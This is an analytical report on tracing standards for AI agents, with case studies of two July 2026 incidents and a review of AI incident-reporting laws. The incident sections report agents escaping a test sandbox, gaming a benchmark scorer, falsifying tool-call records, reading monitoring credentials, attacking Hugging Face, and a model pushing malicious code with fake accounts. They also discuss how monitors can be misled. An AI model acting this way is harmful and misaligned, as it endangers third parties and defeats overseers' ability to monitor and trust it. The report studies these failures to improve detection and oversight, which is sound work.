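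Suppose one employee permits an agent to refund order A, and another permits the same agent to refund order B. The agent then refunds order B while working for the first employee. A rule that checks only whether anyone permitted that refund would allow it. To catch the mistake, the rule must also check whose task the agent was carrying out.

The proof resembles the one for paired runs. A standard trace records the actions, their details and the links between them, but not the permission behind each action, so assigning the actions to different permissions leaves the trace unchanged. With six actions and two permissions, each covering at least one action, 2⁶ − 2 = 62 assignments fit the same trace. Mishra and Sharad's example, which has six actions in Google Drive, Slack and Confluence, doesn't work as printed because grouping the actions by trace and grouping them by tool both put the same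 three Drive actions together. The general proof doesn't depend on this example.

The proof is nearly true by definition, since it assumes that no field identifies the permission. A company could add such a field, and OpenTelemetry can carry it. Mishra and Sharad reply that a useful standard would also have to specify who may issue the identifier, how a sub-agent inherits it, and how to mark an action whose permission is unknown. They propose a gateway that attaches this information to each tool call. In a small test, the gateway added 247 bytes per event and less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls.

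Mishra and Sharad also simulated what happens without such identifiers. Grouping actions by trace recovered a median of 6% of the actions under each permission when agents worked in several services in parallel, and 4% when agents often retried their steps. It recovered 100% in a simulation with sub-agents, because each permission happened to produce one connected trace. Between 20% and 40% of the simulated events had no trace identifier, which made grouping harder than it would be in a well-instrumented system. Mishra and Sharad work at Splunk, which sells software for analysing logs, and nobody seems to have repeated the test with real delegations.

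### Failures without a visible error

None of these experiments measured whether a standard helps people notice silent failures, which existing checks can miss. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) followed a personal-assistant agent that had been in continuous use since March 2026. The system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automatic checks, yet people found about 70% of its silent failures by looking at its output. In the most dangerous cases, the model turned an error message into a plausible story for the user. Wu studied only one system, so the percentage may be very different elsewhere.

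People also find many failures in larger services. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) reports that 38.3% of incidents were reported by people, including engineers and customers, rather than by monitors. Monitoring was less varied in these services, with 25.9 different monitors per 100 monitor-reported incidents, compared with 74.4 in other cloud services. The study covered services that provide AI models, and their incidents may differ from an agent's mistakes.

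Checking only the final result would miss some errors. In the multi-agent puzzles of *MAADBench* (2026), between 7.7% and 30.4% of failed actions occurred in puzzles that the agents still solved. An operator may not care about a wasted search, but an agent that deletes a file causes damage even if it reaches the right answer.

Recording more text doesn't guarantee detection. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cites a test by Advani of five judge models and five kinds of prompt. No combination of model and prompt had an AUROC above 0.65 (0.5 is chance) for recognising false reports of success. For the refund agent, recording the result of an independent database check would probably improve detection more than recording another page of conversation.

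A standard could also require recorders to report what they left out, as OpenLIT does with its capture mode. The trace format in *Beyond Corrected Memory* (2026) includes a "capture manifest", which lists the state of each recorded channel and notes any truncation. A detection rule could check the manifest before reporting that a run had no failures, although the manifest alone wouldn't detect a failure.

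### Sharing rules, tools and data

The indirect benefit depends on whether people can reuse detection work from one agent on another. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) shows how differing log formats can limit this reuse. It set out to check a public collection of 1,242 traces from seven agent frameworks, each with its own log format, for errors that arise when agents work at the same time. Its separate converters could process only 600 of the traces (48%). The detector found no such errors in those 600, so the true rate there is probably below 0.61%, but it could not check the other 642.

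A common format would probably have avoided much of this work. It might not have recovered all 642 missing traces, because some may have lacked information the detector needs.

Researchers can convert traces from different frameworks to a common format when the traces contain the necessary information. In *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (2026), researchers ran an agent in both LangChain and Google's Agent Development Kit, converted both sets of traces to one format, and calculated the same measures of behaviour for each, such as how varied the agent's actions were. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) uses a fixed vocabulary for spans, which lets researchers query traces from different runs and workflows. Both papers show that common formats are practical, but neither reports how many failures people would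 have missed without one.

Tools can also use the same field name for different things. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 studies, concludes that records with the same structure may still differ in meaning. For example, one company's refund tool might record "success" when the bank accepts the request, and another's when the money arrives. A rule shared by both could read each field correctly and still give a wrong answer for one of them. The survey also notes that most methods for converting records need a new adapter for each unfamiliar format. One system used a language model instead, but it succeeded less often as the formats became more varied.

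Researchers benefit from shared data. Several groups, including Madvil and colleagues with their span-by-span framework, have tested diagnostic methods on TRAIL's 148 OpenTelemetry traces. But researchers have reused Who&When just as readily, although it doesn't follow OpenTelemetry's conventions. A published collection in any documented format may be enough for research. A common standard would matter more to a company that wants to run the same rules on many agents every day, because it can't write a new converter whenever a supplier changes its software.

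### Evidence from companies

No published study seems to compare how well organisations detect agent failures with and without a common tracing standard. Surveys of ordinary software show that OpenTelemetry is popular, but they don't make this comparison. Grafana Labs (2026) surveyed 1,363 engineers and technology leaders and found that 50% used OpenTelemetry for traces. The main reasons they gave for adopting it, ease of adoption (41%) and the freedom to change vendors (37%), have little to do with detecting more failures.

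Apica, which sells monitoring software, reports that 95% of survey respondents saw repair times improve by at least 10% with OpenTelemetry. The respondents estimated the improvement themselves, and Apica benefits from the result. Repair time starts after someone notices the failure, so it could improve without any change in detection.

Comparing companies that use the standard with those that don't would also be misleading. In EMA's *Taking Observability to the Next Level* (2025), a survey report hosted by Elastic, 61% of respondents with a mature observability practice used OpenTelemetry. Companies that are good at monitoring seem more likely to adopt the standard. If they also detect more failures, the reason may be their experience, larger teams or better checks rather than the standard.

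Evidence from real operations is scarce even for conventional software. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) mapped 508 studies on observability, anomaly detection and root-cause analysis. Of the studies whose type of evidence was clear, only 16.0% relied on production data or deployments.

### A trial that could settle the question

A useful trial of a tracing standard has to separate the effect of which fields are recorded from the effect of what they are called. It also has to include failures that no existing check exposes, and measure detection and localisation separately.

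The trial could begin by testing whether a standard changes what developers record. Researchers would give many teams the same refund agent and randomly assign each team one of three instructions: record whatever seems useful, follow OpenTelemetry's current conventions, or follow a stricter version that requires recording the agent's choices, their sources and the permission for each action. They would then plant failures and check whether each team's records contain the facts that reveal them. If teams following the current conventions record no more of these facts than teams without a standard, the direct benefit of the conventions is probably small.

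*Can Large Language Models Generate Observability-Aware Code?* (2026) describes a similar test of ordinary software. The researchers injected 1,615 faults into 200 systems written by coding agents and checked whether the logs exposed each fault. Coding agents could also replace some teams in the new trial, which would make it much cheaper.

The next stage would test how well people can use the records. Each team would write detection rules for one agent and then have a day to apply them to another agent, built with a different framework. The researchers would randomly assign the teams to four conditions:

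| | Each framework's own field names | Common field names |
|---|---|---|
| Default fields | Neither change | Tests the common names |
| Default fields plus choices, sources and permissions | Tests the extra fields | Tests both together |

All teams would receive the same runs, so only the records would differ. The main measure would be recall on the second agent at a fixed false-alarm rate, such as 0.1%. Each agent would need thousands of clean runs, because even 3,000 with no false alarms would barely support a rate that low. At least half of the failures should be silent, with the true outcome stored in a database that the teams can't read. The researchers would also record how long each team needed and how often it named the right step.

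The number of teams matters more than the number of runs. Suppose recall varies between teams with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and an improvement of 10 points would be large enough to matter. For an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the number of teams on each side is about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² / 10² ≈ 35

With 18 teams in each of the four conditions, 36 of the 72 teams would use common names and 36 would have the extra fields, so the same teams could test both changes. Testing whether the two changes work better together would take more teams.

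Partway through, the researchers should also switch the common field names from one version of the conventions to the next without warning the teams. This would show how many rules stop working and how long the teams take to notice. A trial with stable names would overstate the benefit of conventions that are still changing.

A company with many agents could then test the standard in daily use by switching its departments over in random order. *Artifact for Service-Level Energy Modeling and Experimentation for Cloud-Native Microservices* (2026) mentions OXN, a tool researchers have used to measure how different recording settings change the time needed to detect failures in ordinary cloud software. The company could measure detection time for its agents by regularly planting harmless failures in test accounts and noting who or what found each one, and when. It shouldn't rely on the number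 of reported failures, because a department that gets better at detection may report more failures even if its agents make fewer mistakes.

Companies could use the outcome to decide where to focus their effort. If common names improve recall only on the second agent, they are most useful to companies with many agents or suppliers. If the extra fields help regardless of their names, companies can start recording them now without waiting for a stable standard. If neither change helps with silent failures, companies would do better to spend the money on independent checks of what the agent actually did.

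## What the records showed in two incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, agents under test attacked real targets in two incidents, one at OpenAI and one at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Both organisations had records of what their agents were doing. At OpenAI, staff saw the first warning signs more than six weeks before the main intrusion.

### Warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a program. It had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do, and ran the agents in an environment meant to have no direct internet access. The agents got out by exploiting flaws in an internal service that supplied their software packages. Hundreds of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models.

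OpenAI later published a technical report with a detailed timeline. The table lists the main signals and whether data, interpretation or escalation was missing each time. Data were missing if responders lacked a fact they needed. Interpretation was missing if the fact was available but nobody examined it or grasped its importance. Escalation was missing if the people who knew about a problem didn't reach anyone who would act on it. OpenAI doesn't classify the signals this way, so the last column is a judgement based on its timeline.

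| Date | Signal | What happened next | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The messages continue into July | Escalation |
| 27 June | A security tool reports a port sweep, which is a search for services that accept connections | Staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue | Interpretation |
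| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that an intruder has administrator access to the package service | They rebuild the service and block the flaw | Interpretation |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests | Agents reach the internet the next day | Escalation of the earlier findings |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI's timeline shows no alert | Interpretation of the transcripts |
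| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by unknown AI agents | OpenAI asks the next day whether its own data are affected | Data on whose agents they were |
| 19 July | A security tool reports unusual activity linked to the package service | Staff begin stopping the tests five and a half hours later | Data linking the alert to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | The two companies compare their evidence | Nothing |

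The first message dates from 12 May, when an agent in a training run asked others to upload a file it lacked. The request looks harmless, so the team that noticed the message board two weeks later may not have seen a security problem. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the board or understand its importance.

On 27 June, the staff on call found that OpenAI's agents were exchanging messages through the package service and using it to reach other parts of the network, but they advised that the run didn't have to stop. The agents had gained administrator access to the service only the day before, so stopping the run would probably have cut the compromise short. Because the run was a test of hacking skills, hacking may have looked normal to the staff. Uber's analysts face a similar difficulty with alerts from authorised security tests.

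The agents' activity overloaded the service and caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI discovered the compromise while restoring the service. Staff took it offline, preserved its storage, removed a shared password from new runs and reported the flaw to the developer. These repairs were sensible, but they addressed how the agents had got in, not why they kept trying. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Agents were back on the internet less than two days after the rebuilt service came online.

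OpenAI's timeline then contains no alert until 19 July. The agents' transcripts included their reasoning, which was often explicit about cheating. But OpenAI's monitoring of agents' reasoning had mainly covered the coding agents its employees used, not research tests.

The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, but staff did not begin ending the tests until 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets from OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for the security monitoring tool. Those credentials might have allowed an agent to interfere with the monitoring.

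### How Hugging Face reconstructed the attack

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a system that uses a language model to separate likely threats from everyday noise in security telemetry. Several signals became suspicious when the system connected them. The intrusion took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one pages somebody within minutes on any day. That change suggests the company saw room for a faster response.

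Hugging Face then gave the full log to analysis agents to work out what the intruders had done. The agents put the events in order, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an interactive replay of the log, counts 17,613 actions in about 6,280 clusters. Even at one minute per cluster, a person would need more than 100 hours to read them all.

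Most of the agent's actions failed, according to Fortune (2026), so their number is a poor measure of the damage. Adrien Carreira, who worked on the reconstruction, noticed that whenever the agent asked a cloud service to do something destructive, it used a setting that only simulates the effect. Because this setting is an argument of the call, a trace with only OpenTelemetry's default fields would omit it, and an investigator might conclude that the agent had tried to destroy Hugging Face's systems.

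Some evidence lay outside Hugging Face's own records. In September, outside researchers found a large set of links that the agents had created on a public website and decoded more than 80,000 pieces of code from them. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face hadn't known about this set of links, although it said the code duplicated material it already had. Hugging Face therefore seems to have understood the methods well without finding every place the agents had left traces. The links had been public for over two months, and some contained credentials, which Hugging Face had revoked in July.

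### When safety filters block the defenders

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models, which required sending them many real attack commands. The providers' safety filters blocked these requests because the filters couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out.

Making the filter stricter or more lenient wouldn't solve this problem, because an attacker and an investigator can submit exactly the same commands, and the text may not show which of them sent it. The paired runs in TelemetrySuffBench were impossible to diagnose for the same reason. A provider could get the missing information another way, for example by verifying security teams before they need help.

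Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with openly available weights, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the attack data and the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before an incident, and says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models. The advice seems sound for any company that keeps detailed agent records, because logs that contain passwords are risky to send to an outside provider even if the provider accepts them. But a smaller company may not have the hardware or staff to run a capable model itself.

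### How the two companies matched their evidence

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. Neither company yet knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists the contact under 16 July, based on a conference talk by OpenAI.

The companies discovered the connection three days later. While investigating its alert, OpenAI found that the agents had stored files, including Hugging Face credentials, in an account on another company's service. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after an intrusion into its systems. It had also found the same outside account in its evidence, along with the network name of OpenAI's package service.

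The credentials alone might have been a coincidence, because the agents had found some Hugging Face credentials in public places where other attackers could also have found them. The outside account and the name of an internal OpenAI service made a coincidence much less likely.

Careless redaction could have prevented the match. If each company had replaced credentials with codes calculated with its own secret key, the same credential would have had a different code in each company's records. To match the records, the companies would have needed to keep the original values somewhere secure or agree on a shared method.

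### What outside investigators found in the transcripts

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI on about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the message board. They estimate that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran an unreleased research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

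The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked, so that they could get a passing score on impossible tasks. No single transcript could have shown how the attack developed, because one agent would post a discovery and hundreds of others would use it. The agents communicated through a channel that nobody had set up for them, so no recorder linked their runs, and the investigators had to match messages on the board with the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them.

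The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't recover the missing timestamps with the time and computing power available, so the investigators had to estimate them. Even a basic trace would have saved a good deal of work, but it probably wouldn't have stopped the attack, because nobody was reading the transcripts as they came in.

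Parts of the record were also missing, often because an agent's working environment had been reset. To measure the gaps, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They estimated that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Other companies could use this check whenever they have two independent records of the same runs.

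False entries are harder to deal with than gaps. In at least 96 transcripts, or roughly 7%, agents falsified tool calls, so that the record showed one command while another ran. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to return "SPOOFTEST". The investigators found only small, obvious experiments of this kind, but couldn't rule out subtler ones. The agents' stated purpose was to deceive the automatic scorer, not human reviewers.

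OpenAI reports that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts, unless the monitors use a different record from the one the investigators received. In either case, the falsified calls show why a recorder should be outside the agent's reach.

Wijk and colleagues also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the material, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits to produce well over a thousand pages of analysis. The model made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. It had also taken part in the attack, so the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them, though they saw no case of this. Checking a sample of the transcripts with a second, unrelated model would cost little, but two models can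 share the same blind spots.

### Reasoning monitors and the decision to stop

OpenAI has since extended its reasoning monitors to training runs and tests of its most capable models. It aims to cover every use in which a model has access to tools. The monitors check the agent's reasoning and actions together for signs of deception, cheating, sabotage or attempts to get around security controls.

OpenAI has also changed its rules for responding. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags worrying activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a page is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds, and on tools that can stop all tests of one kind across the company.

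The new rule makes pausing the default. On 27 June, the run continued because the staff saw no need to stop it. If the port sweep had triggered a page under the new rule, they would have had to pause the run, because they had already confirmed that the agents were responsible.

OpenAI estimates that its present monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI had improved its searches for this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, which gave the monitor an advantage that no monitor would have had in July. A fairer test would use incidents that its developers hadn't seen. OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer for coding agents on a set of the transcripts and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions, but this result has the same limitation.

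An earlier warning also doesn't guarantee an earlier response. OpenAI's staff had a correct alert two weeks before the breach and let the run continue, so the new paging rule may matter more than the extra day of warning.

The rule will be workable only if false alarms are rare. ExploitGym launched tens of thousands of agents. If a monitor wrongly paged staff about 1% of 20,000 runs, they would have to examine 200 false alarms, which would take up to 100 hours at 30 minutes each. OpenAI's estimate doesn't include a false-alarm rate. Cheating is common in training and tests and is usually no worse than looking up an answer, so the monitor has to distinguish ordinary cheating from an attempt to break out.

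Reasoning monitors also depend on agents writing down what they intend, as the agents in this incident did. At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts expressed a clear interest in altering the record of their actions, but Wijk and colleagues found that these agents didn't seem interested in disguising their reasoning. One agent wondered whether anybody was recording its thoughts. Future models may be more careful if they learn that monitors read their reasoning.

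### Replaying the AISI incident

AISI also discovered its incident through a security signal. UK AISI's *Incident Report* states that on 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. The cause was a test in which agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the test had started on 25 July and included seven models. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the 122 runs.

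Nine of those ten runs used Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model overstepped in 21% of its 43 runs, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 35%. The other six models did so in one of their 79 runs. In the most severe case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

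OpenAI's agents had to break out to reach the internet, but AISI had deliberately given its agents access. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that nobody had told AISI's agents to avoid it. A rule that flagged every outside connection would therefore have raised many false alarms. To recognise the attack, a monitor would have needed information showing that the people on the other end weren't part of the test. AISI no longer gives agents internet access by default in these tests.

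The records showed what Mythos 5 had done but left its reasons uncertain. In August, AISI still didn't know when the agent had understood that its actions were real, or how far it had believed it was in a fictional scenario. If the agent had made an honest mistake about its surroundings, telling it which people were real should help. If it would have attacked them anyway, the problem lies in the model's behaviour, and clearer instructions may not be enough.

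For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built simulated copies of the original test and ran models in them. They studied the models' actions and reasoning, and asked the models directly about the limits of the task. As in July, Mythos 5 often concluded for invalid reasons that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

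In the most informative replay, Mythos 5 was told that its target was a real person with no part in the test. UK AISI reports that this did not lower the rate of attacks. If a mistaken belief about the target had been the main cause, correcting it should have made attacks less common. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend such experiments for diagnosing failures because a transcript alone can't provide this evidence.

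In July, the model wrongly called the situation simulated when the maintainer was real, but in the replay the target really was simulated, so a model that disbelieved the researchers' statement would have been right. Some of the attacks may therefore have come from models that recognised the replay as a test. Repeating a mistaken refund wouldn't have this weakness. Using a real target would remove the doubt but put someone at risk. The model's answers to direct questions help a little, because they show that it could often recognise the harm, but they don't prove that it did so while it was attacking.

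Rare behaviour is as hard to reproduce here as in the refund test. If only one run in 43 leads to an attack as severe as the worst one in July, 100 new runs would produce two or three such attacks.

Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. A monitor that reads "these people are simulated" may accept the claim and let the attack continue. Anthropic's classifier for coding agents avoids this risk by ignoring the agent's text, but it also misses any intentions the agent reveals there. A company could run both kinds of monitor and investigate when they disagree. Järviniemi and colleagues also recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

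Anthropic published its own analysis on the same day, 23 October, and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of the test. Researchers could limit the comparison to replays in which the model doesn't mention a test, but a model can recognise a test without saying so.

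## Incident reports that governments require

OpenAI, AISI and Hugging Face all published detailed accounts of the July incidents, but another organization might not have. Reporting laws make some disclosures of this kind compulsory. These laws differ in who must report and how quickly, and most apply only after an AI system has done serious harm.

### Seven choices in a reporting rule

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines how nine US industries, including nuclear power, aviation and healthcare, report incidents. It divides the design of a reporting system into seven choices. The table applies these choices to the text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a law on developers of frontier models, the most powerful AI models.

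| Choice | Options | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning from incidents or holding someone accountable | Keeping the state informed, with fines for failing to report |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims or outsiders; a regulator or another body | Developers must report and the public may, to an office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety, and security breaches that injure people |
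| How far the risk developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Mostly harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for developers |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Exempt from public-records requests |
| What follows | Sharing, publication, audits or regulatory action | The office reviews reports, may pass them to other agencies, and sends lawmakers anonymised totals every year from 2028 |

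A reporting system can aim to learn from incidents or to hold someone accountable, and this goal affects most of the other design choices. Companies are less likely to admit mistakes if a regulator can fine them for what they admit. But a regulator that wants to hold someone accountable needs names and evidence, so anonymous reports are less useful to it. Wei and Heim note that few systems pursue both goals, and suggest building separate ones. In aviation, for example, NASA collects voluntary reports because it doesn't regulate airlines.

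Who has to report an incident determines which records the government receives. In July, for example, OpenAI and Hugging Face each held only part of the evidence. Users may know about harm that neither company can see, but they rarely tell the government. In a European poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers with a product problem reported it to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and 10% to a government agency.

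In the refund agent's case, a list of order references that doesn't show which customer each order belongs to is a hazard. The hazard can cause harm once the agent uses the list for real customers. If the agent picks order B, the result is a near miss if a check blocks the payment and a harm event if the payment goes through.

Near misses are usually far more common than harm. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and less than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate is that healthcare has up to 300 near misses for each event that causes harm. Nobody knows whether AI agents have a similar ratio, but a rule that requires reports only of serious harm would probably miss most of the evidence about how they fail.

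The framework has no separate category for speed, although a deadline limits what a report can contain. A company may know within three days that an agent entered someone else's system, but still not know why. The outside investigators at OpenAI needed six days, with a powerful model's help, just to examine the transcripts. Wei and Heim suggest that companies report severe AI incidents quickly and send details later. The government could then respond early without forcing the company to guess at the cause.

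### The rules at the end of 2026

The table covers the main European and US rules as of early December 2026. CIRCIA is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, and CISA is the US cybersecurity agency that will enforce it.

| Rule | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Current force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, serious incidents | A high-risk AI system leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment | National market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Since 2 August 2026, but the rules that define "high-risk" start later |
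| EU AI Act, logging | Use of a high-risk AI system | Nobody by default; authorities can request the logs | Keep logs for at least six months | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | One of a signatory's most capable models contributes to a serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office, and national authorities where relevant | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary since July 2025; the legal duty behind it has applied since 2 August 2025 |
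| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" with a frontier model | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nearly the same list as California's | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger | From 1 January 2027 |
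| CIRCIA | A substantial cyber incident at a critical-infrastructure organisation, or a ransom payment | CISA | 72 hours; 24 hours after a ransom payment | Waiting for a final rule |

The EU changed several AI Act dates in July. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time, which made compliance harder than expected. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones the main high-risk requirements to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and education, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts.

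The EU did not postpone the reporting duty in Article 73. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* says that duties the amendments don't address keep their original dates, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives that date as 2 August 2026. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those the EU postponed. Until December 2027, a provider could argue that it has no high-risk system to report on.

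Under the amendments, a company that develops both the model and the system built on it will also usually report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, rather than to a national authority. The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on Article 73 by August 2025. Its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), published that September, describes the reporting duty as both an early warning system and a way to hold providers accountable, the two goals that Wei and Heim found hard to combine. The Commission does not seem to have published a final version.

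The EU AI Act's logging duty could help investigators even when nobody files a report. Under the 2024 text, a high-risk system must record events automatically throughout its life, and both its provider and the company using it must keep the logs they control for at least six months. But the Act doesn't prescribe a trace format or list the fields an agent's log must contain, so a company might decide that timings and tool names are enough. The duty also probably wouldn't cover a refund agent, because ordinary customer service isn't among the Act's high-risk uses.

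After a serious incident, the provider must investigate and assess the risk. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. A company that wants to test a repair should therefore use a copy. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can order a company to retain data, which could stop a nightly deletion job from destroying a trace.

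California and New York use nearly the same definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four kinds of event:

- Somebody gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- Harm results from a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
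- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out such behaviour don't count.

The definitions are similar because New York amended its law to bring it closer to California's. The governor signed the amendments on 27 March, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that they also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue face these fines, but smaller frontier developers must also report.

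New York kept its shorter deadline, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes. Its duty to report also starts earlier. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that California requires a report only when an incident has definitely happened, while in New York a reasonable belief that one has happened is enough. New York's deadline runs from when the developer learns facts that would justify that belief. If an event met New York's definition, a misjudgement like the one OpenAI's staff made on 27 June, when they let the run continue, might not excuse a late report.

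CIRCIA is the least settled of the US rules. It applies to organisations in 16 sectors, but Covington warns in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) that the final rule could change its scope considerably. Mascellino reports in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) that the rule went to the White House on 1 October and was still pending on 10 November. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA. Other organisations can use CISA's new voluntary form to report whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider. A company attacked by somebody else's agent could choose "hacking", but CISA wouldn't learn from that label that no person had planned the attack.

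### An agent in another company's system

Suppose an agent escapes from the test network while a developer is testing its hacking skills. It enters another company's system with a stolen password and reads some files. The other company revokes the password, and nobody is hurt and nothing is lost. Of the rules in the table, probably only the voluntary EU code would call for a report.

The AI Act's reporting duty would probably not apply, for three reasons. A hacking test isn't a high-risk use. The harm is too small, unless the files contained personal data and reading them breached a fundamental-rights obligation. The Act also exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. That exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act treats such testing as something a provider plans, so an accidental escape probably wouldn't count.

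The EU code is broader because it lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches. A signatory would have five days to send a first report. It could still argue that the breach wasn't serious or, if the model was unreleased, that the exemption for testing applied.

In California and New York, only the part of the definition about deception could apply, because nobody was injured. The developer would have to decide whether the agent had deceived it, whether the test was designed to bring out deception, and whether the episode showed a higher risk of catastrophe. In July, agents falsified tool calls to fool an automatic scorer during tests of hacking skill. Lawyers would need the transcripts to establish what happened, and they could still disagree about whether a scorer is part of the developer's "controls or monitoring".

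An earlier version of New York's law would probably have covered the escape. According to the National Law Review, the incidents that had to be reported under that version included critical failures of technical controls and unauthorised use of a model. An agent that leaves a sealed network has got past a technical control, whatever it intended and whether or not it hurt anyone.

CIRCIA would require the company whose systems the agent entered, not the developer, to report the incident, and only if that company belonged to a covered sector. CISA's 2024 proposal covers incidents that have a substantial effect, such as a major loss of confidentiality, or that involve access gained through a compromised supplier. Reading a few files might not qualify. Data-breach laws could still require a notice if the files contained personal details.

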